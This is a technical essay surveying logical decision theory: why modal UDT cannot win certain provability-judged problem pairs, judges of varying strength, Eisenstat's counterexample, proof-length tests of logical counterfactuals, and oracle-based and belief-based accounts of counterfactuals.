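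Always taking action 1 wins problem 1, and always taking action 2 wins problem 2. To win both, a theory would have to take action 1 at every level in problem 1 and action 2 at every level in problem 2, since PA proves only what is true at every level. This is impossible at level 0, because every box is true there, whatever outcomes we put in the gaps, so the theory takes the same action in both problems. If that action is 1, PA does not prove that the theory takes action 2 in problem 2. If it is 2, the theory loses problem 1.

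LaVictoire put the argument in terms of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. PA can prove that if PA is inconsistent, a theory takes the same action in both problems. So PA also proves that if the theory takes action 1 in problem 1 and action 2 in problem 2, then PA is consistent. A theory that won both problems would provably take these actions, so PA would prove its own consistency.

Modal UDT with PA wins problem 1 if it tries action 1 first, because it takes action 1 at every level. In problem 2 the same agent does this:

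| Level | First sentence that PA proves | Action | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | A = 1 → U = 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | A = 1 → U = 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | A = 2 → U = 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 and above, or none | A = 2 → U = 0 | 2 | 0 |

The agent takes action 2, as problem 2 requires, but PA cannot prove that it does because of what happens at levels 0 and 1. If the agent tries action 2 first, it wins problem 2 but loses problem 1. A stronger proof system doesn't help, since all the agent's searches already succeed at level 0.

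The optimality theorem does not apply, because the two problems are not extensional. Since PA is consistent, an agent that always takes action 2 and one that takes action 2 exactly when PA is consistent both take action 2, but problem 2 rewards only the first. According to *A primer on provability logic*, we may replace a sentence inside a □ by another if the two are *provably* equivalent, but having the same truth value is not enough.

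LaVictoire's problems meet a standard of fairness that Eliezer Yudkowsky had suggested, if we accept PA as the predictor. Under this standard, a problem may depend on what the agent does and what it is predicted to do, but on nothing else about it. Someone with a stricter standard could still call the problems unfair. LaVictoire was uneasy about the name "modal UDT" because the agent fails at something that updateless decision theory should intuitively be able to do.

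### A stronger judge

The impossibility proof uses only level 0, which has no bearing on what PA+1 proves, so the difficulty might disappear if the reward depended on proofs in a stronger system. A commenter on *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* considers N actions and N problems, where problem i rewards the agent if PA+M proves that it takes action i. The commenter thinks "there exists a decision theory which wins at all of them" exactly when M ≥ N−1.

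The claim was tentative, and it is false whenever there are at least two actions. The following refutation does not come from the forum discussion. At levels 0 to M, PA+M is inconsistent and proves everything, so all N problems give their reward whatever the agent does.

1. At level 0 the theory takes the same action in all N problems, because every box is true.
2. Take a level n no higher than M, and suppose that the theory has acted alike in all N problems at every level below n. The outcomes at those levels were also alike, since every problem paid. What is provable at level n depends only on the levels below it, so the theory acts alike at level n too.
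3. The theory therefore takes the same action in all N problems at level M. Call this action c.
4. PA+M proves "A = i" only if it is true at level M and every level above. So PA+M can prove the required action in problem c, but not in any other problem.

A modal decision theory wins at most one of the N problems, however large M is. A stronger judge ignores more levels, but it also gives the reward unconditionally at more levels, and the theory cannot distinguish the problems in time to win more than one.

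The commenter based the condition M ≥ N−1 on the bound of m+1 possible actions, which holds for a single modal problem. If M ≥ N−1, levels 0 to M can include N different actions, but these occur at different levels of one problem. To win, the theory would need different actions at the same level, M, in different problems.

### Where the second incompleteness theorem comes in again

A commenter in the same thread argues that LaVictoire's proof breaks down with PA+100 as the judge. The original proof ends with PA proving its own consistency, which is impossible. With the new judge, according to the commenter, it ends with PA+100 proving that PA is consistent, which is not a contradiction.

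But the new judge changes both halves of that statement. A theory that won two of the problems would make PA+100 prove that *PA+100* is consistent, as the following argument for problems 1 and 2 and any M shows. Argue inside PA:

1. Assume that PA+M is inconsistent. It then proves everything, so both problems pay.
2. PA can check the proof of the contradiction. PA therefore proves that PA+M is inconsistent, and hence that both problems pay.
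3. "Problem 1 pays" and "problem 2 pays" are now equivalent, and PA proves that they are. By the second substitution theorem, which a comment on *A primer on provability logic* uses to construct fixed points, we can exchange two such sentences anywhere in a modal formula. So the theory takes the same action in both problems.

PA thus proves "if the theory acts differently in problems 1 and 2, then PA+M is consistent". If the theory won both problems, PA+M would prove that the theory takes action 1 in one and action 2 in the other, so PA+M would prove its own consistency, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out.

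For the case of two actions, the commenter also suggested a particular agent, which chooses between them according to whether its search for a proof succeeds. The comment does not specify the search. The natural choice is to take action 1 if PA proves "A = 1 → the problem pays", and action 2 otherwise. This agent takes action 1 at every level in problem 1 and wins. In problem 2, its behavior is:

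| Level | Does problem 2 pay? | Action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to M | yes | 1 |
| M+1 | no | 1 |
| M+2 and above, or none | no | 2 |

Up to level M, problem 2 rewards the agent even though it takes action 1, so the search keeps succeeding. The search also succeeds at level M+1, because it depends only on lower levels. But A = 2 was false at level M, so the judge can no longer prove it at level M+1, and problem 2 stops rewarding the agent. The search therefore fails from level M+2 on, and the agent switches to action 2.

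The agent takes the right action in both problems, which may be why the solution looked trivial. But the reward depends on a proof in PA+M, and PA+M can't prove that the agent takes action 2 in problem 2. PA+(M+2) could prove it, but if the reward depended on a proof in PA+(M+2) instead, the agent would switch two levels later. Searching for proofs in a stronger system doesn't make the switch come earlier.

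### Why success makes the problems look alike

An even shorter refutation suggests what would have to change. Suppose that a theory won both problem 1 and problem 2. Then there would be real PA+M proofs of the two required actions. PA can check these proofs, so PA would prove that both problems are won. The sentences "problem 1 is won" and "problem 2 is won" would be provably equivalent, and exchanging them would make no difference to the theory. It would therefore take the same action in both problems and lose one of them.

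This argument applies to any sound judge whose proofs a program can check, including ZFC, and it still works if the two problems have different judges. It doesn't use levels. It assumes only that the problems have the same winning outcome and that the agent learns about them solely through what is provable about outcomes.

The restriction on what the agent can learn is essential. A program that compared the problem's text with a stored list could take action 1 in problem 1, action 2 in problem 2, and so on. It would halt quickly, each of its actions would be provable in PA, and it would win all N problems even if provability were judged in PA. A modal decision theory cannot do this because it has no access to the text.

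### Prizes with labels

We can instead leave the agent as it is and change the prizes. Let problem i pay a prize gᵢ that no other problem pays, again on condition that PA+M proves A = i. The theory that took a different action in each of N worlds at level 1 can make use of these prizes:

> Take the first action i for which PA proves U = gᵢ. If there is none, take action 1.

With PA+1 as the judge, it wins all N problems, however large N is. In problem j:

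1. PA+1 is inconsistent at levels 0 and 1, so the outcome is gⱼ at both. As before, the theory takes action 1 at level 0 and action j at level 1.
2. At level 2 the judge considers only level 1, where the theory took action j. It proves A = j, and the outcome is gⱼ. The theory has received gⱼ at both lower levels, so it takes action j again.
3. The same reasoning applies at every higher level.

The theory takes action j at every level from 1 on, so PA+1 proves that it does, and it really wins gⱼ. Any stronger PA+M also works as the judge. PA does not, because at level 0 the theory still takes the same action in every problem. The judge therefore needs the strength of PA for one problem and of PA+1 for two or more.

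The prizes have to count as different outcomes for the agent. Fallenstein groups outcomes that are equally good and gives the decision theory only the groups, so if all the prizes were worth the same, their labels would disappear and we would have the original N problems again. Making the prizes differ slightly in value, for example by a cent, is enough to avoid this.

Modal UDT does not benefit from the labels in the same way. Suppose that there are two problems, with prizes of $11 in problem 1 and $10 in problem 2, and that PA+1 is the judge. If modal UDT uses PA and tries action 1 first, it wins problem 1. In problem 2 it behaves as follows:

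| Level | First sentence that PA proves | Action | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | A = 1 → U = 11 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | A = 2 → U = 11 | 2 | 10 |
| 2 | A = 1 → U = 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 3 | A = 1 → U = 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | A = 2 → U = 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 and above, or none | none | default | 0 |

At level 1 modal UDT takes the required action, but only because PA proves that action 2 would bring $11, a prize this problem does not offer. PA can prove this because the agent has not yet taken action 2. At level 2 the agent returns to action 1, and from then on the judge has no proof that it takes action 2. Trying action 2 first is no better, because the agent then takes action 1 at level 1. The winning theory avoids these switches between actions because it does not evaluate what an action would lead to. It uses the prize only to identify which problem it is in.

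### A judge that no program can run

Without labels, modal UDT can still win all N problems if the judge is PA+Π₁, the system that has every true Π₁ sentence as an axiom. This result is also not in the forum posts, but its proof uses only facts about PA+Π₁ from the discussion of predictors. Let problem i pay $10 if PA+Π₁ proves A = i, and let modal UDT search for proofs in plain PA.

1. PA+Π₁ can prove whichever action a modal agent takes, and PA can carry out the argument for this. So in problem i, PA proves "if A = i, then PA+Π₁ proves A = i", which amounts to "A = i → U = 10".
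2. Modal UDT therefore stops during its search for the $10. Suppose that it stopped at some other action c. Since PA is sound, it would take c and really get the $10, so PA+Π₁ would have proved A = i. That is impossible, because PA+Π₁ proves only truths.
3. So the agent takes action i. PA+Π₁ proves that it does, and the problem pays.

The short refutation does not apply to this judge because it relied on PA being able to check the judge's proofs, which PA cannot do here. In some of the N problems, the agent therefore gets the $10 even though PA cannot prove that it will, which allows the agent to act differently from one problem to another. The drawback is that such a judge requires a second-level oracle.

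## Whether inconsistent models are the right place to look

A modal agent judges an action it never really takes by what happens in the models of PA where it does take it. One can accept every calculation about these models and still doubt that they show what the action would lead to. The case for using them has four steps:

1. The agent's real action is a mathematical fact, so any other action is mathematically impossible.
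2. Models of PA make such impossible alternatives precise.
3. The chicken rule ensures that every action has a model in which the agent takes it.
4. So an action would lead to whatever happens in the models where the agent takes it.

### The case for models as worlds

The alternatives may not have to be mathematically impossible. We could suppose that the program still outputs "five" but an outside force makes the agent's hand take the ten. Jessica Taylor describes this causal approach in *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*. It solves the five-and-ten problem, but it requires supposing that a physical law is broken, which may have other effects besides the action. It also leaves other copies of the program unchanged. In Newcomb's problem the predictor runs the agent's code, so moving the agent's hand does not change the prediction, and the agent would take both boxes. To change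 all the copies together, we have to suppose that the program has a different output.

Reasoning from an impossible supposition can be meaningful. Scott Garrabrant gives the example of 3SAT, a problem for which a fast algorithm would yield fast algorithms for every problem in NP. Even if no such algorithm can exist, "if 3SAT had a fast algorithm, P would equal NP" seems right, while "if 3SAT had a fast algorithm, P would not equal NP" seems wrong.

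Models of PA handle such suppositions without contradiction. A program and its copy have the same output in each model, so the predictor's copy changes along with the agent. But if a program really halts, its output is the same in every model, so models offer no alternative outputs for a program that could finish running on a computer. A defender can reply that such a program searches only proofs up to some length, so it may not find a proof of what it will do. The limit on proof length might then provide the alternatives that the models were meant to provide.

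A commenter on Slepnev's 2011 agent at first thought the chicken rule had solved a long-standing problem, since it gives a consistent theory of each action's consequences. The commenter then noticed an easier way to get such theories: replace the agent with an equivalent program whose output PA cannot determine. But this requires first finding every copy of the agent in the world, which is what the proofs were for. The chicken rule avoids this because it is part of the agent's own code.

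The last step is the weakest, because the existence of a model does not show how much it resembles reality. Hamkins also treats models of arithmetic as possible worlds, and under one of his notions of possibility, a statement is possible if it is true in some end-extension. Every model of PA is an end-extension of the standard model, so all of them are possible from the standard model, and none counts as closer than another. But for decisions we need the alternatives that differ from reality only in the action and its effects.

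A modal agent's action follows from the answers to its proof searches, so any model in which the agent acts differently must also give a different answer to at least one search. That difference can do harm if the payoff depends on something besides the action, as in a very simple problem that Sam Eisenstat devised before Troll Bridge.

### Eisenstat's example

Action 2 always pays 5. Action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and nothing if it is not:

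```
World:  if A = 1 and PA is consistent,    then U = 10
        if A = 1 and PA is inconsistent,  then U = 0
        if A = 2,                         then U = 5

Agent:  if PA proves "A = 1 → U = 10", take action 1
        otherwise take action 2
```

The agent is a shortened modal UDT. Action 2 is sure to yield 5, so the agent has no reason to search further once it fails to prove that action 1 yields 10.

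PA proves "A = 1 → U = 0". Eisenstat's proof, in *a counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals*, adds the opposite assumption to PA and derives a contradiction. Let T be PA plus the axiom "A = 1 and U ≠ 0", and argue in T:

1. If PA were inconsistent, action 1 would pay 0. But U ≠ 0, so PA is consistent.
2. The agent took action 1, so its search succeeded, and PA proves "A = 1 → U = 10".
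3. PA can check that proof and the agent's code, so PA also proves A = 1.
4. PA therefore proves U = 10. It now proves both halves of T's extra axiom.
5. Adding an axiom that PA already proves cannot make PA inconsistent. Since PA is consistent, so is T.

T thus proves its own consistency, so by the second incompleteness theorem T is inconsistent. PA therefore refutes "A = 1 and U ≠ 0".

PA does not also prove "A = 1 → U = 10". At level 0 the search succeeds, and the agent takes action 1 and gets nothing. At every other level, and in reality, the search fails because of what happens at level 0, so the agent takes action 2 and gets 5. The models therefore give a definite result for action 1, which is that the agent would get nothing. But PA is consistent, and one would expect an agent that took action 1 to get 10.

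Eisenstat considered several ways to defend the payoff the models give. Perhaps our intuitions about impossible situations are too weak to support a definite 10, and we should give some probability to each payoff. Even then, it would be surprising if a good account of counterfactuals made the less plausible payoff certain. Or perhaps counterfactuals depend on what one knows, and PA cannot prove its own consistency. But if PA only lacked information, it should leave the payoff of action 1 open. Instead, PA proves that the agent takes action 1 only if PA is inconsistent, as if the agent controlled PA's consistency. The same apparent control keeps the agent in *Troll Bridge* from crossing.

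Eisenstat locates the error in step 2, which infers from the action that the proof search succeeded. The search causes the action, so this inference runs from effect to cause. The inference is logically valid, but we don't normally revise our beliefs about an action's causes when we ask what its effects would be.

The same error arises when an agent reasons with probabilities instead of proofs. In a later discussion, Eisenstat described proof-based UDT as a special case of evidential decision theory that recommends an action only when every reasonable assignment of probabilities to mathematical sentences would recommend it. Under any assignment that gives theorems probability 1 and action 1 a positive probability, the probability of getting nothing given action 1 is 1, so changing the probabilities cannot fix the example.

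### Cutting the link from the action to its causes

In a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, there is a standard way to block such inferences. To find out what an action would do, one cuts the arrows leading into it, sets its value, and follows only the arrows leading out. Eisenstat complains that we have no good counterpart of this procedure for logic.

*sketch validity criterion for logical counterfactuals* proposes operating on a simple graph whose nodes are the valid sentences of a logical system, starting with the axioms. An arrow runs from one sentence to another if the second follows from the first. The aim is to confine a counterfactual's effects to some beliefs. But two sentences that follow from each other have arrows in both directions. "The agent takes action 1" and "the search succeeds" are equivalent in this way, so the rules of inference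 alone don't determine which arrow to cut.

One could instead choose an order for the sentences in advance. Eisenstat was pessimistic about finding one that is not arbitrary, and thought it absurd that there should be a fact about whether 417 × 596 = 248532 comes before or after 251 × 622 = 156122. An order that depends on what the agent has yet to learn does not suit the version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, because there the agent has to ask what would follow from suppositions it already knows to be true or false. Another option is to put the agent's decision first and everything else after it. According to Eisenstat, that works wherever proof-based UDT works and fails on the example above, because it treats whatever provably follows from the action as an effect of the action.

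Formal tests of causal reasoning may not expose the error either. David Galles and Judea Pearl gave axioms for causal counterfactuals in 1998. A participant in a 2015 workshop on decision theory checked three of them, reading "x leads to y" as "PA proves x → y". Two hold automatically. One is that x leads to x, and the other is that if x leads to w, adding w to x does not change what follows. Both hold in Eisenstat's example too, so they cannot rule out its conclusion.

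The third axiom, reversibility, can fail. It says that if x and w together lead to y, and x and y together lead to w, then x alone leads to y. If y and w are provably equivalent sentences, both conditions hold whatever x is, but x need not imply y. A reader of the analysis doubted that this was a defect, since a causal loop might have several stable states.

### Shorter proofs as a sign of real consequences

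At the same workshop, held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Garrabrant proposed a test that needs no causal order. Under this test, ψ is a genuine counterfactual consequence of φ if the shortest proof of φ → ψ is much shorter than the shortest proof of φ → ¬ψ. The test suits the five-and-ten problem with a limited search, because "A = ten → U = 10" follows from two lines of code, while a proof of "A = ten → U = 0" has to go through the agent's whole decision. The participants looked for counterexamples, found none for a while, and began calling the proposal the Trolljecture.

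Eisenstat's example is a counterexample to the conjecture. PA proves "A = 1 → U = 0" and does not prove "A = 1 → U ≠ 0", so the payoff of 0 is correct according to the conjecture.

But Garrabrant had deliberately left the proof system open, partly to exclude cases where PA cannot prove the right conditional but we believe it because a stronger system has a short proof of it. Eisenstat's example looks like such a case. PA+1 has the consistency of PA as an axiom, so it can prove "A = 1 → U = 10" directly from the world's code.

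A second version of the example, in which the agent searches only proofs of length up to n, is harder to dismiss because PA proves both conditionals. The argument for "A = 1 → U = 0" still works, and its length grows only logarithmically in n, since the proof has to mention n but not go through n cases. PA also proves "A = 1 → U = 10", because running the agent shows that it takes action 2. But any such proof is longer than n, since otherwise the agent would find it and take action 1, and PA would prove that the payoff was both 10 and 0. So the wrong conditional always has the shorter proof in PA, and we can make the gap as large as we like by increasing n.

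Patrick LaVictoire revised the conjecture after discussions with Jonathan Lee and Holger Dell. The version in *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* reasons from assumptions that contradict each other. Given some axioms, let d(φ) be the length of the shortest proof of φ. The value of φ is

d(¬φ) / (d(φ) + d(¬φ)).

If φ has a 100-line proof and ¬φ needs a 900-line proof, the value of φ is 0.9. This works even if the axioms are inconsistent, as long as the contradiction is hard to reach. One can therefore reason fairly confidently about mathematics in which Fermat's Last Theorem is false, but an assumption with a very short disproof gives hardly any guidance.

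For Eisenstat's example, LaVictoire's axioms include both "PA is consistent" and "A = 1", which contradict each other because the agent takes action 1 only where PA is inconsistent. U = 10 follows from these axioms in a few steps, while a proof of U = 0 has to use the second incompleteness theorem. U = 10 therefore gets the higher value, as it should. The revised conjecture says that for modal agents in modal worlds, the correct payoffs are the ones with high values with PA+k for a large enough k. LaVictoire meant the conjecture for judging agents from outside and made no claim about an agent that used these values to choose its actions.

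Eisenstat found a counterexample to this version too, and later remarked that there was nothing deep about it, because it is easy to produce statements whose truth is hard to work out. The following illustration of the difficulty is not Eisenstat's own, and its world is not a modal one. Let X be a false sentence about the result of a very long calculation, with no short disproof. Action 1 pays 10 if X is true and nothing if it is false, action 2 pays 5, and the agent takes action 1 exactly if PA proves X. Now assume PA+1 and A = 1:

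1. The agent took action 1, so PA proves X.
2. If X were false, the calculation would give a PA proof of ¬X, and PA would be inconsistent. PA+1 rules this out, so X is true.
3. Therefore U = 10.

This proof is short, while a proof of U = 0 has to be long, whether it carries out the calculation or works some other way. So U = 10 gets a value near 1, although X is false and action 1 would give U = 0. The proof's first step is again an inference from the action to the search that produced it. Adding the consistency of PA fixed the original example but did not remove this kind of inference.

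One reader of Eisenstat's second counterexample at first found the payoff of 10 quite natural, but then recognized the reasoning that had refuted the original conjecture. The reader still preferred proof length to the alternatives. If we never reason from an action back to mathematical facts, we can't work out what other programs that depend on the same facts would do.

### Counterfactual Induction

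*Counterfactual Induction* builds proof lengths into the betting market of logical induction. In logical induction, ordinary conditional probabilities are unreliable when the supposition is almost certainly false. The market quickly prices such sentences very low, and traders can then distort the conditional probabilities for little money. *Counterfactual Induction* also argues that people don't find conditional probabilities by division. When someone asks us how a shortage of Estonian lumber would affect the price of pencils, we imagine the shortage and see what follows.

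Its first definition uses a set of assumptions S, possibly inconsistent. The value of a sentence φ is the length of the shortest proof of a contradiction from S and φ, divided by the length of the shortest such proof from S alone. If the shortest proof from S alone has 1,000 symbols and adding φ cuts this to 100, the value of φ is 0.1.

Under this definition, a sentence that has nothing to do with S gets the value 1, and so does its negation. A forum commenter who objected to using proof length in general gave an example that shows why this is strange. If 52 × 63 were 3126, then 51 × 63 would be 3063, but it would not follow that some map needs five colors. Adding "some map needs five colors" to the false multiplication doesn't shorten the proof of a contradiction, so the first definition gives that sentence the highest possible value.

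The post therefore treats the ratio, with an adjusted denominator, as an upper limit and adds conditions. The values of φ and ¬φ must sum to 1, sentences that are equivalent by propositional logic alone (given S) must have equal values, the assumptions must have value 1, and the value of "φ or ψ" must not exceed the sum of the values of φ and ψ.

The resulting values need not be probabilities. Suppose exactly one of four events will happen, and every statement that it is among a particular one, two or three of them has the value ½. The conditions on negations and on "or" allow this, but the values of the four statements that name three events sum to 2, and their probabilities would have to sum to 3. The post proves that suitable values exist for every set of assumptions that is consistent in propositional logic, but only without the condition on "or". With that condition, their existence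 is expected but not proved.

The post does not discuss Eisenstat's example, but we can apply the post's definition to it. Let S contain "A = 1" and enough axioms of PA to prove "A = 1 → U = 0". S is consistent, so the shortest contradiction from S alone counts as infinitely long, and U = 10 gets the value 0. If we add the consistency of PA, U = 0 quickly leads to a contradiction and gets a low value, as in LaVictoire's version. But then the example with the long calculation gives the wrong answer again. The new conditions make the values more orderly but don't distinguish the effects of an action from its causes.

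### Agents with probabilistic oracles

Taylor's agent uses evidential decision theory (EDT) rather than models or proofs. It calculates its probability of winning given each action. In the five-and-ten problem, this normally fails if the agent is certain that it will take the five. Calculating the probability of winning given that it takes the ten then requires dividing by zero, and a bad arbitrary value for that probability can make the agent keep choosing the five.

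Taylor noticed that this situation is extremely unstable. If the agent has even a tiny chance ε of taking the ten, the division is possible and gives the right answer. Taylor therefore uses a conditional oracle, a device that reports whether the probability that one program outputs 1, given that another program outputs 1, is above or below some number. The oracle's answers can be random, and its queries can be about programs that call it.

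The oracle's answers must accurately describe programs that use those same answers. To exclude arbitrary answers about events of probability zero, Taylor also requires the distribution of answers to be a limit, or a mixture of limits, of answers that are correct for nearby distributions. These nearby distributions give every possible pattern of answers positive probability. A fixed-point theorem shows that a suitable oracle distribution always exists.

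In the five-and-ten problem, each nearby distribution gives taking the ten positive probability, so the oracle correctly reports that the agent wins if it takes the ten. This also holds in the limit, where the agent takes the ten with certainty. The agent's expectations about taking the five come from rare errors by the oracle, not from an inconsistent PA, so Eisenstat's argument does not apply directly. Taylor left open whether some version of Troll Bridge would defeat the agent.

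Rare slips can mislead the agent too. For problems with three actions, Taylor splits the agent in two. Suppose the first part either stops, for a payoff of 0, or passes control to the second part, which chooses between ½ and 1. The second part should choose 1. But suppose that normally the first part passes and the second chooses ½, and that with probability ε both slip together, so that the first stops and the second chooses 1. Then:

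- Given that the second part chooses 1, the first has stopped and the payoff is 0.
- Given that it chooses ½, the payoff is ½.
- Given that the first part passes, the payoff is ½, which is better than stopping.

Both parts stick to their usual choices however small ε is, so in the limit the agent gets ½ when it could have gotten 1. Taylor recognized this after publishing the post and suggested an oracle with more than two possible answers, which would let a single agent choose among all the actions at once. The problem would remain for agents that make several decisions in a row or share a payoff with others.

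The chicken rule would not help such an agent. If the agent takes an action exactly when its probability of doing so is 0, no value for that probability can be right. A proof-based agent avoids this paradox because PA can fail to prove that the agent won't take the action.

### Counterfactuals as beliefs

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski distinguishes two views of what an account of counterfactuals should do. On the inferential view, we should reason about a possible action exactly as we reason about new information. In logic, this means adding "A = a" as an axiom and seeing what follows, so modal UDT is a direct application. Demski thinks this view is probably wrong, because agents that follow almost any version of it refuse to cross the bridge.

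Eisenstat favored a subjective view. Probability theory made progress when people set aside which beliefs are correct and studied only which combinations are coherent. Similarly, an agent could have basic beliefs about what its actions would lead to, with few constraints. One is that if the agent takes an action, its belief about that action has to match what happens. A proof that action 1 yields nothing would not force the agent to lower its estimate of action 1.

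Demski objects to letting an agent's counterfactual estimates differ from its conditional ones, because such an agent would accept a set of bets that together are sure to lose it money. Eisenstat came to accept this argument. Demski proposes that the two kinds of estimate should agree in reality but may differ in a hypothetical situation, such as the one assumed inside a proof by Löb's theorem.

Demski explains the proposal with Troll Bridge, but it also applies to Eisenstat's payoffs. Suppose an agent estimates that action 1 would yield 10 and action 2 would yield 5, and keeps these estimates whatever PA proves. It then takes action 1 at every level. Action 1 yields 0 at level 0 but 10 at every higher level, so PA does not prove "A = 1 → U = 0". If the agent is confident that PA is consistent, its conditional estimate for action 1 can therefore also be close to 10. This agrees with its original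 estimate, although the agent's design does not guarantee agreement in every hypothetical situation.

This agent has the right estimates from the start, and Demski has not found a way for an agent to learn them. In a repeated Newcomb's problem, for example, the small box holds $1, and the large box holds $10 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box. If the agent believes that its choice doesn't influence the contents, experimenting won't contradict that belief. When it takes only the large box, it gets $10 and concludes that it would have gotten $11 by taking both. When it takes both, it gets $1 and concludes that the large box alone would have given it nothing.

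Conditional bets might solve this, because the market refunds a bet on an action the agent does not take, so only bets on actions it takes would win or lose money. But in logical induction, the usual conditional bets respond to proofs, so the agent again refuses to cross the bridge. Demski is looking for bets that the market refunds in the same way but that do not have to follow every proof about what an action implies.
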